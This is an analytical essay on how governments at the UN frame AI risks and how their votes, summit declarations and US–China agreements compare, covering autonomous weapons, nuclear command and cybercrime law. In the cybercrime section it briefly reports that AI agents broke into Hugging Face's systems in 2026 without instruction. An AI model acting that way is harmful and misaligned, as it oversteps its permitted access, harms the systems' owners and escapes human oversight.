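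The United States has warned about repressive governments' use of AI under both Biden and Trump. Biden's administration warned about governments that use AI to censor and repress their own people. Under Trump, Vance warned in Paris about authoritarian regimes and their surveillance, and Kratsios warned the Council about "systems of political control". This concern may be the most stable element of the American position, but the table omits it because it fits none of the six categories. As a remedy, Biden's officials wanted allies to adopt common principles, while Trump's want them to buy American systems.

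**China's** emphasis varies more by venue than by year. Its speeches in the Assembly are general and mild. In 2025, according to Digital Watch, it said that AI and network technologies "also bring potential risks", without specifying them, and asked for equitable benefits. In the Council, its ambassadors have named terrorists, arms races, strategic miscalculation and, in 2023, systems that people could no longer control. The only complaint it makes in both places is about unequal access, usually with American export controls in mind.

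**Russia** is missing from Digital Watch's highlights on AI for both debates, although it gave long statements on AI to the Council in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Those statements repeatedly stressed inequality and Western dominance and denied that the Council should act. A government that considers AI a subject for the Assembly might be expected to raise it in the General Debate, so Russia's absence from the highlights suggests that it speaks about AI mostly when others have put it on the agenda.

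**Britain** has changed its emphasis more than any other major power. Dowden's 2023 speech gave that debate's main warning about loss of control. In 2025, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Digital on Day 3 of UNGA80*, the government described AI as the UN Charter's "most powerful new lever" for raising living standards, and the harms it named were caused by people: states using AI for repression, criminals using it online, and authoritarian governments manipulating language models so that chatbots answer "in the voice of their propaganda". In autumn 2026 the government returned to accidents and human control. Britain has had three prime ministers and two governing parties in that time, but the technology and the news also changed, so it is hard to know which mattered more.

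**The European Union** speaks mainly about rules. It told the 2025 debate that it had adopted its own AI law and wanted "an equivalent level of ambition" internationally. Its members and neighbors talk more about hostile states. Four of the six governments in the misuse row for 2025 are European, as are four of the seven in the disinformation row. Latvia and Czechia described disinformation, jammed satellite navigation and sabotage as parts of one campaign, though Czechia did not mention AI in that context. The countries nearest to Russia tend to see AI as one more tool in a conflict already under way. Greece is the main exception in the EU. It was the only member state among the 22 governments that raised unequal access or concentrated power, and one of only two governments anywhere that mentioned jobs. The Netherlands and Estonia are also exceptions because they talked mostly about opportunities.

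**African states** account for much of the growth in complaints about access. That row included only Morocco in 2023 and seven African states in 2025. By then Morocco was warning instead that countries that fail to use AI waste economic opportunities. Several other African states raised different points. Namibia wanted a global standard that would keep AI from replacing human judgment. Ghana complained that algorithms isolate people by feeding them more of what they already believe. The Central African Republic proposed a global charter on digital governance and ethical AI, and Lesotho, which has plentiful clean energy, offered to host data centers. Mozambique's speech covered four of the six categories, more than any other African government's.

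**Latin American states** have no common position on AI, but a few repeat the same concerns from year to year. Costa Rica raised autonomous weapons in both 2023 and 2025, and in 2025 it named AI governance as one of three great global challenges, along with nuclear weapons and the environmental crisis. Brazil has complained about concentrated power or unregulated platforms in every debate since 2023. Venezuela, Nicaragua and Cuba describe AI as a new form of domination by rich countries or their companies. President Fernández of Argentina, who in 2023 called the effect of AI on work the biggest challenge, was the only leader from the region to raise that subject in the 2023 or 2025 lists.

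**Small island states** use the language of existential risk, but seldom about AI. St. Vincent and the Grenadines included AI among existential threats in 2023. In 2025 the Bahamas applied the term to climate change, and Jamaica to criminal networks that deal in cybercrime, weapons and drugs. Their statements on AI vary widely. Barbados worried about truth and Grenada about schooling. Micronesia wanted talks on military AI, modeled on the negotiations behind the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. Samoa hoped AI would help plan its energy supply. Antigua and Barbuda had supported a ban on autonomous weapons by 2026, one of the firmest positions in the group. None of these governments has a large army or an AI industry, so protecting such interests has little influence on their positions.

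**Gulf states** are the most optimistic group. In 2025, the United Arab Emirates and Oman presented AI as a way to develop, and the Emirates offered to help other countries build their capacities while respecting "their national values and priorities". None of the Gulf states complained about access to AI, presumably because they can afford it. But Saudi Arabia called military AI dangerous and wanted international laws on it. Bahrain, which in 2022 had mentioned AI only as a help to its economic recovery, now asked for a convention to govern AI's development. In 2023, Qatar was the only Gulf state to list deepfakes among its worries.

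Wealth predicts a government's emphasis better than region does, with some exceptions. Germany in 2023 and South Korea in both years raised unequal access even though they are rich. South Korea did so partly because it wants to lead on the issue. Germany's 2023 speech also called for rules on AI weapons, which made it similar to one from Costa Rica.

### Jobs remain at the margin

Two countries raised labor disruption in 2023 and two did in 2025, while the number of speeches mentioning AI nearly doubled. Counting Meloni brings the 2023 total to three. Grenada could also be counted for 2025, since it said that the skills of yesterday cannot meet the needs of tomorrow's jobs. But it was arguing for better schools and did not predict unemployment.

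Only a few Security Council members have ever brought up jobs, which is not surprising in a body responsible for peace and security. Jobs are also rarely mentioned in the General Assembly, which is more surprising because heads of government can talk there about anything their voters care about. Work did get sustained attention at the Paris summit, but the organizers had made it one of five official themes.

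The most pointed remark about labor in the 2025 debate may have come from the Holy See, an observer. Reaching Critical Will quotes its foreign secretary, Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher, citing Pope Leo XIV's view that AI brings new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". According to Digital Watch's paraphrase, Mozambique's president had used nearly the same words six days earlier. He may have been echoing the pope, in which case half of the labor row for 2025 is based on the pope's wording.

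### Did loss of control spread in 2026?

Gallagher also said that AI makes choices autonomously and produces results its programmers did not foresee. That is closer to a warning about loss of control than anything Digital Watch recorded from a member state in the 2025 debate. Two countries, both with close ties to AI developers, gave such warnings in 2023, but Digital Watch recorded none in 2025.

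Attention to the danger declined similarly in the Council before 2026. In July 2023 China, Ecuador and Mozambique raised it in some form. In December 2024 South Korea was the only member to present it as a reason to act, and in September 2025 a handful of the dozens of governments that spoke did so, Guatemala most precisely. At least one government raised the danger each time, but few raised it more than once.

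In September 2026 the Security Council held a meeting devoted to runaway AI. Guterres named it as an existential threat, but France was the only permanent member that came close to adopting that warning at the meeting. In November Britain's prime minister gave the clearest warning of any government in a statement to Parliament.

Rahman's account of what leaders asked in the General Debate, as Global Issues reported it, mostly concerns concentrated power: who designs AI, who benefits from it and who assumes the risks. He singled out one speaker's line, "No machine possesses democratic legitimacy. No algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility." That argument is about who may govern, and it would apply equally to an AI system that obeyed every instruction. He concluded that governance must respond to developing countries and avoid a divide in which a few countries and companies control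 the technology. Many speakers did raise questions of control, so the 128 speeches could in principle contain a much larger shift than his account suggests.

The first Global Dialogue, in July, showed a similar pattern. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) lists the summary's recurring themes, and loss of control is not among them. More than 60 ministers attended, and delegations worried about losing control of AI could have said so, since the Assembly had put safety and human oversight on the agenda. The meeting took place before diplomats had begun discussing the summer's break-ins, and some of those ministers may since have changed their minds.

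This evidence suggests that the risk of losing control of AI got more attention in 2026 from UN officials, scientists and a few governments. Most of those governments are rich, and several have frontier AI companies or testing institutes. A count of the 2026 speeches by theme could overturn this conclusion if it showed that dozens of delegations meant runaway systems when they spoke of control. But the best available summary of the speeches suggests that most were asking who would be in charge.

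## What the same governments signed and voted for

Between 2023 and 2026, the governments that gave these speeches also voted on AI in the General Assembly and signed declarations at summits, and the United States and China made promises to each other. Governments come under more pressure over votes than over speeches, but a recorded vote, unlike a speech, forces them to answer yes or no to specific wording.

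How much a commitment requires of a government depends on its kind. A **binding** text, usually a treaty, creates legal duties only for the countries that ratify it. A **political** text is a promise or a shared opinion that nobody can enforce. A **procedural** text sets up a meeting, a report or a body. The General Assembly can only make recommendations to its members, so its resolutions on AI are political at most, and many are mainly procedural. The table gives votes in the order for–against–abstaining.

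| Date | Text | Result | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Call to Action, military AI summit in The Hague | About 60 countries, including the US and China | Political |
| Dec 2023 | Resolution on autonomous weapons | 152–4–11 | Procedural |
| Mar 2024 | US-led resolution on AI and development | No vote | Political |
| Jul 2024 | China-led resolution on AI capacity | No vote | Political |
| Sep 2024 | Blueprint for Action, military AI summit in Seoul | About 60 countries, without China | Political |
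| Sep 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights | Open for signature | Binding if ratified |
| Sep 2024 | Global Digital Compact | No vote | Political |
| Nov 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | Two countries | Political |
| Dec 2024 | Resolution on autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 | Procedural |
| Dec 2024 | Resolution on AI in the military domain | 159–2–5 | Political |
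| Dec 2024 | UN cybercrime convention | No vote | Binding if ratified |
| Aug 2025 | Terms of the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | No vote | Procedural |
| Dec 2025 | Resolution on autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Procedural |
| Dec 2025 | Resolution on AI in the military domain | 167–5–5 | Procedural |
| Dec 2025 | Resolution on AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Political |
| Feb 2026 | Declaration, military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain | 35 of 85 countries | Political |
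| Feb 2026 | Members of the Scientific Panel | 117–2–2 | Procedural |
| Sep 2026 | US–China channel for AI incidents, and AI dialogue | Two countries | Political |
| Nov 2026 | Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons | Consensus | Procedural |
| Nov 2026 | Russian-led draft on AI governance, in committee | 79–57, with 42 or 47 abstentions | Political |

Only two of these texts are treaties, and neither covers weapons. The AI summit declarations, from Bletchley to New Delhi, were political too.

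### Development and access

The United States wrote the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which members adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*, 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. Members agreed to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and to help developing countries share in it. They also called on one another to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law.

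China followed on 1 July with a resolution on building developing countries' capacity to use AI. The Assembly adopted it with American support, again without a vote. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said he had proposed it because the gap between developed and developing countries was widening. He also criticized planned American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, which he thought would split the world's standards and rules.

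The two resolutions fit the speeches well. Unequal access was the risk governments raised most, and it was also the subject on which every member let a text pass. But adoption without a vote means only that nobody asked for one, and neither resolution sets an amount of money, computing power or training that anyone must supply. Governments that complained about power rather than access got little more than a call for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which did not oblige anyone to lift an export control.

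The consensus broke in late November 2026, when the Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes reported 47 abstentions in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), while the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported 42 in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). According to EconoTimes, the draft's sponsors wanted the Assembly to affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on civilian uses of AI in development, and to support the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Every member state has a seat on the committee, which handles economic questions, so the full Assembly usually votes the same way. The Assembly was to consider the draft in December.

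Governments could vote against this draft without opposing the sharing of AI. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the sponsors were going back on something members had already agreed, and were trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States said the draft favored particular technologies and approaches. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted no. Mexico voted yes but asked members to respect the mandates that the Panel and the Dialogue already had.

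Zambia said it abstained because nobody had secured the money that poor countries would need to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue. Unequal access is a common complaint in speeches, and Zambia found that the draft did not address it.

Kommersant lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea as the draft's co-sponsors. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told the newspaper that Western states had tried to stop it, and that its supporters wanted to build their digital future without dictation from a few countries and corporations. Russia had used this argument to seek poorer countries' support in the Security Council since 2023. The draft passed in committee with 79 votes, which is fewer than half of the UN's members and the lowest support for any AI text in the table that all members could vote on.

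### A vote on forty scientists

The Assembly created the Scientific Panel without a vote in August 2025. When the panel's 40 experts came up for approval on 12 February 2026, the United States requested a vote. The Assembly approved them 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted yes, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

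The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's authority. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that the selection of the Panel's members had not been transparent. Guterres said the UN had chosen the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by three UN offices and agencies. The 40 include two Americans and two Chinese. The objection about authority is hard to square with the Panel's mandate, which doesn't let its experts tell any government what to do. The objection about transparency is more reasonable, because outsiders can't easily see why the UN chose those 40.

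Ukraine abstained because it objected to one member, the Russian specialist Andrei Neznamov, not because of AI risk. Since 72 of the 193 member states did not vote, the result shows how isolated the United States was, but not that the whole Assembly was eager.

### Autonomous weapons: who votes no

The resolution on autonomous weapons that Costa Rica announced in the 2023 General Debate built on an earlier joint statement on the subject. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, notes that 70 states made that statement in 2022.

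The Assembly has adopted a resolution every year since, each going a little further than the last, though none bans or limits a weapon. In 2023 members asked the Secretary-General for a report on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical issues, to which the Red Cross and the arms industry could also contribute, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). In 2024 they set up talks in New York open to every UN member, the first such talks on this subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). In 2025 they asked the countries negotiating in Geneva to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

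The Assembly votes on each text twice. Its First Committee, on disarmament, votes in October or November, and the full Assembly in December.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Voted against in the Assembly | Abstained in the Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
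| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Ukraine; Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye; China, India; Fiji, Nicaragua |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |

The 2024 names come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), and the 2025 names come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

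Committee and Assembly totals can differ because some delegations miss one of the two votes. In 2024, for example, Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their yes votes in December, which raised the total from 161 to 166, as *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains. Comparing the committee's 164 in 2023 with the Assembly's 166 in 2024 therefore gives a false impression of growth. In the committee alone, support went from 164 to 161 to 156, then rose to 163 in autumn 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has been about as high as it can go from the start, and the changes are among the countries that withhold it.

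The **United States** voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and no in 2025, after its change of administration. **Israel** went from abstaining to voting no. **India** voted no in 2023 and abstained in 2024. In 2025 it was not listed among the no votes or the abstentions, so it either voted yes or did not vote.

**China** abstained all three times. In July 2024, according to Oneindia, Fu expressed support for a possible Assembly resolution on military AI and pointed to China's part in the talks on autonomous weapons, yet China abstained on such a resolution five months later. In the Security Council, China had called for human control of weapons and an end to arms races. Abstaining lets a government keep saying such things without helping to start negotiations that could constrain its own army.

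In 2024 six countries on or near Russia's borders abstained: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. Human Rights Watch observes that many of the states that opposed the resolution or abstained had invested heavily in military AI. These six have a more specific motive, since they expect to need the technology against Russia. In 2025 Lithuania told the Security Council that AI was a cornerstone of modern deterrence. But by December 2025 only Poland among the six still abstained. Ukraine no longer did, and its president had just said that rules for AI in weapons were as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear arms.

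Two governments did nearly the opposite of what they had said. Saudi Arabia called for international laws on military AI and autonomous weapons at the 2025 General Debate. Within three months it abstained on autonomous weapons for the third year running, and also on the broader resolution on military AI. It may have found the texts too weak, but a government that wants laws would normally vote for the only resolutions that lead toward them. Burundi stressed autonomous weapons in the Security Council in September 2025 and asked for international standards, then voted against all three of that year's resolutions on military AI. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) does not list Burundi among the governments that explained their votes on autonomous weapons and military AI.

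The opponents object to less of the 2025 resolution than their votes suggest. The United States, Iran and Russia asked for votes on the resolution as a whole or on parts of it, and the full Assembly voted on eleven paragraphs separately. Five of the eleven drew no votes against, and the most disputed paragraph drew five votes against and 14 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) records that in the committee version, members expressed concern about "the risk of an emerging arms race" and about miscalculation, escalation and weapons reaching armed groups. Speakers from countries including Singapore and Pakistan had made the same points. The worry about **military escalation** therefore has very wide support on paper, and the dispute is about what it should lead to.

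### Geneva after the deadline

Guterres had called on states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons. The forum for this was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, where experts have discussed the subject for more than a decade. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In the expert talks, nearly 130 countries agreed on 5 September 2026 on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons systems. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. The agreement removed one of Russia's standing arguments in the Security Council, that the experts had not even agreed on basic terms.

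The convention's parties met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Most participating governments disagreed, arguing that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind.

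The conference ended with a compromise that postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework. The experts have a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and will recommend at the end which form it should take. A government can therefore help write the text without having accepted that it will be legally binding.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a significant step forward and noted that the consensus rule made an immediate mandate for a treaty impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Frederico Meyer of Brazil: "Diplomats are very slow." Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, conceded that the outcome could be seen either positively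 or negatively.

Guterres's deadline can therefore no longer be met, although the date has not yet arrived. ABC News describes it as a deadline for launching negotiations, which is less than he called for in 2023, but the parties did not launch them either. They cannot now agree to make the rules binding before 2028. The talks will continue past 2026, as France and other governments had asked.

A majority could still bypass the Geneva talks and negotiate in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions were negotiated outside the convention in roughly this way. Those treaties are weaker because the largest military powers stayed out, and those powers would probably stay out of a new treaty too.

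### AI in armies and in nuclear command

Besides autonomous weapons, armies use AI to analyze intelligence, plan operations and propose targets. The Netherlands and South Korea drafted a resolution on military uses of AI more broadly, which the Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024, according to UNRIC. Members called for responsible and human-centered use. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it.

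A year later the sponsors asked for slightly more, a three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026 at which states would exchange views and consider next steps. Support rose to 167, but five countries now voted no: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States objected that the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to a global regime with centralized control (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Since a three-day exchange of views would not itself control anything, the objection makes sense only as a worry about what the meeting might lead to. Kratsios had made the same kind of argument in the Security Council six weeks before the committee voted.

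As with autonomous weapons, individual paragraphs of this resolution were less controversial than the whole text. The First Committee voted separately on fourteen paragraphs, and three received no votes against.

The resolution on **nuclear command** was new in 2025 and much more divisive. The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons. Klare explains that the resolution reflects a fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" a system that advises commanders, who might then launch weapons hastily or by mistake.

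The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against. China, India and Pakistan, the other three nuclear-armed states, did not.

Britain, France and the United States voted against a commitment they had already made in 2022, to keep human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. Since they had already accepted the principle, they probably objected to the Assembly demanding it and attaching a reminder that they are supposed to give up the weapons. The 44 abstentions may reflect similar discomfort among countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, though governments abstain for many reasons. A country can also reinterpret or drop a promise it made on its own more easily than one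 that 192 other governments can cite against it.

The 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which have renounced nuclear weapons altogether, repeated the demand on 4 December 2026 at their first review conference. They called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control, citing the risks of AI in command systems. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. The treaty binds its parties, but this call is political.

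### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea also started a series of summits on military AI, separate from the AI safety summits. The military AI summits are the main place where governments sign up to principles for their own armed forces' use of AI.

At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries endorsed a short Call to Action on the responsible use of military AI. The United States and China signed, Israel attended but did not sign, and the Dutch had not invited Russia. Signatories accepted that humans remain responsible for military uses of AI but did not restrict any weapon. The United States also introduced a political declaration there, with principles for armed forces, which more than fifty countries have since joined. An early draft of the declaration committed states to human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, but the final version,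 in November 2023, left that commitment out.

About 60 countries, including the United States, Britain and France, endorsed the Blueprint for Action at the second summit on military AI, in Seoul in September 2024. It contains commitments to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, and to prevent AI from helping anyone spread weapons of mass destruction. China, which had signed at the first summit in The Hague, sent a delegation to Seoul but declined to endorse the Blueprint, as did roughly thirty other countries.

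The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. They also agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI where consistent with national security.

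The number of signatories therefore fell by about two fifths in three years, while the use of AI in war spread quickly. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister, compared the position of governments to a prisoner's dilemma, since each would like limits but fears limiting itself while its adversaries go ahead. Ghana's ambassador had described the same problem to the Security Council in 2023. The American withdrawal is easier to explain, because the administration that took office in 2025 objects to common rules on AI in almost any form. It had voted against the Dutch and South Korean resolution two months earlier.

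Ukraine's signature shows that a country at war, using AI every day against a stronger enemy, can accept principles about human responsibility. Ukraine may have given up little by signing, but several countries at peace would not sign.

### Washington and Beijing

The two countries with the most advanced AI have twice made promises to each other on the subject, and neither time in a treaty.

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, at a summit of Pacific countries. According to the White House, both leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed that armies should develop AI prudently and responsibly. The two countries had never said this together before. The commitment is short and political, with no means of checking it, but China had refused a longer text with the same principle in Seoul two months earlier. China seems to have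 found it easier to give this assurance to its main rival than to sign a document drafted by that rival's allies.

The second understanding came out of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Officials from both countries had discussed AI during trade consultations earlier that month, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls those exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. The visit at first seemed to have produced nothing in writing. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reported that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

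The next day, 26 September, both governments issued statements saying they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session in November, according to the Associated Press article *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which is relevant to military escalation whether or not AI is involved. The Associated Press found the Chinese statement light on details.

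The U.S. and Chinese accounts use different terms for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still uses "artificial intelligence". It also calls the November session the "next round", which implies that China counts the September talks as the first.

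Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, gave the fullest account of the agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that he said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them and how to maintain human oversight. Each side should also be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. These topics concern **loss of control** without using the term, which is striking from an administration whose president had promised the General Assembly not to rein AI in. They are consistent with what Kratsios told the Security Council, however, because he had accepted dialogue and refused only global governance.

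It is unconfirmed whether the November session took place. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Bessent had said the two countries had launched the dialogue, but that may mean only that they had announced it. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as coming later that month. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

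Those gaps matter more in a warning channel than they would in a declaration of principles, because a channel works only if someone answers it and each side is willing to admit that one of its own models has gone wrong. A government will hesitate to admit that unless it knows what the other will do with the information. If the two sides have not agreed on how serious an incident must be to require a warning, each can decide afterward that its own did not qualify.

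### Disinformation, labor and misuse

No worldwide treaty deals with AI-generated **disinformation**, although it was the most widely shared concern at the Council's first meeting on AI. The closest equivalent is a political agreement, the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, in which governments called on technology companies to help people identify AI-generated material, for example through labels, watermarks and certificates of authenticity. The Assembly adopted the Compact as part of the Pact for the Future, without a vote on the text itself, after members refused by 143 to 7 to consider a Russian amendment to the Pact on protecting countries from interference in their domestic affairs. The call is addressed to companies and does not commit governments to stop spreading false content themselves.

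The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, has gone further with a binding convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must protect democratic processes and adopt transparency requirements, including for identifying AI-generated content. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day, but neither Russia nor China has signed. The convention mostly binds governments that already had such rules or were writing them, and it exempts national defense.

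**Labor disruption** has led to even less international action, as one would expect of a risk that two or three governments a year raise in the General Debate. No government has proposed an international rule to protect jobs. In the American-led resolution of March 2024, members agreed to study AI's effects on the labor market and to soften the damage for workers, especially in developing countries. Giorgia Meloni had promised the Assembly in 2023 to take up AI in the G7, and in September 2024, under Italy's presidency, the group's labor ministers adopted an action plan on AI at work. The plan is a political commitment that deals largely with skills, safety and workers' rights. The Paris summit similarly promised observatories to study jobs.

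**Misuse** is different because older treaties already forbid much of it. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons no matter who or what helped design them. Governments also agree easily that terrorists must not have weapons of mass destruction. The General Assembly adopted its resolution on that subject without a vote in the same session in which it divided over military AI, according to Reaching Critical Will's record for 2025.

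The newest treaty is the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 24 December 2024. Russia started the process in 2019, and many Western governments resisted it before joining the negotiations. More than 60 countries signed in Hanoi in October 2025, including Britain, China and Russia. The European Union signed as an organization, but only some of its members signed in Hanoi. The United States did not sign. The convention will bind the countries that ratify it once 40 have done so.

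The convention applies to AI, although it was not written for it. Countries must make it a crime to break into computer systems, interfere with data, or commit forgery and fraud by computer, whether the criminal wrote the code by hand or had a model write it. The chapter on child sexual abuse material covers representations of children as well as recordings, so it may apply to AI-made images like those of the schoolgirl in Boric's 2023 speech. Adults have less protection, because the offence of sharing intimate images covers only recordings of something that actually happened, which excludes deepfakes.

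The convention's offences also require intent, which limits how it applies to the events of 2026. A gang that sends an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers is committing a crime under the convention. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody had told them to, and it is hard to say whose intent a prosecutor would have to prove. Human rights groups object that governments could use the convention's broad powers to collect and share electronic evidence against journalists and dissidents.

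## When a shared worry leads to an agreement

Saudi Arabia and the United States both acted differently from what their speeches suggested. In 2025, Saudi Arabia asked the General Assembly for international laws on military AI, then abstained on the resolutions that led toward them. President Trump rejected global control of AI on 22 September 2026, and within four days the US and Chinese governments had announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

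### What a speech tells a rival

The risks governments emphasize have still been a fair guide to what they will negotiate about. Their most common complaint, unequal access, led to resolutions that passed without a vote. Few speakers mentioned jobs, and no proposed rule followed. Costa Rica brought the issue of autonomous weapons to the Assembly soon after announcing in a speech that it would.

Changes of tone can be informative too. Obama's softer words about Iran in 2013, for instance, were a clue to the secret talks behind them. Baturo and colleagues report that members of Russia's inner circle saw the country's 2015 speech as a key summary of its foreign policy and apparently knew the contents weeks in advance. Officials who prepare a speech that carefully probably mean what is in it, or at least want others to believe it.

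Governments can exaggerate their worries in speeches without direct penalty. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*, and Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much they can convey. In their simplest example, adapted here to diplomacy, a government's true worry about a risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Other governments want to respond with exactly that much effort, but the speaker wants them to do more, by an amount *b*. Listeners know this and discount what they hear, so the speaker can't make fine distinctions believable. If *b* is 0.1, the most it can convey is whether its worry lies above or below 0.3. Once *b* reaches 0.25, listeners learn nothing from the statement.

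The size of *b* depends on the risk. Washington and Beijing both lose if a computer error starts a nuclear war, so *b* is small and even a bland sentence about it is informative. When China complains about export controls on chips, it wants other governments to do far more than they would choose to, so they learn little from its words about how much harm the controls cause. This is only a rule of thumb, because the model has one speaker and one listener, while a General Debate speech reaches every government and the voters at home.

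Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described how a government can make a message credible by giving something up now or by arranging to lose something later if it backs down. A UN speech does little of either. Saudi Arabia did not visibly lose anything by abstaining. Britain's spending on an institute that tests models and the years Costa Rica's diplomats have spent working on the issue of autonomous weapons are better evidence of their governments' worries than any speech.

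Speakers also have audiences at home. *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes negotiators as sitting at two tables, one with foreigners and one with the domestic groups whose approval they need. Trump's phrase "globalist scheme" sounds as if he meant it for the domestic groups. It may even have made the deal with China easier by making clear at home that he did not support global governance.

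Rivals also hide what they would accept, because the other side will push for their limit once it knows what that is. China refused the military AI text in Seoul, then gave Biden the same assurance about nuclear decisions two months later, which fits this pattern.

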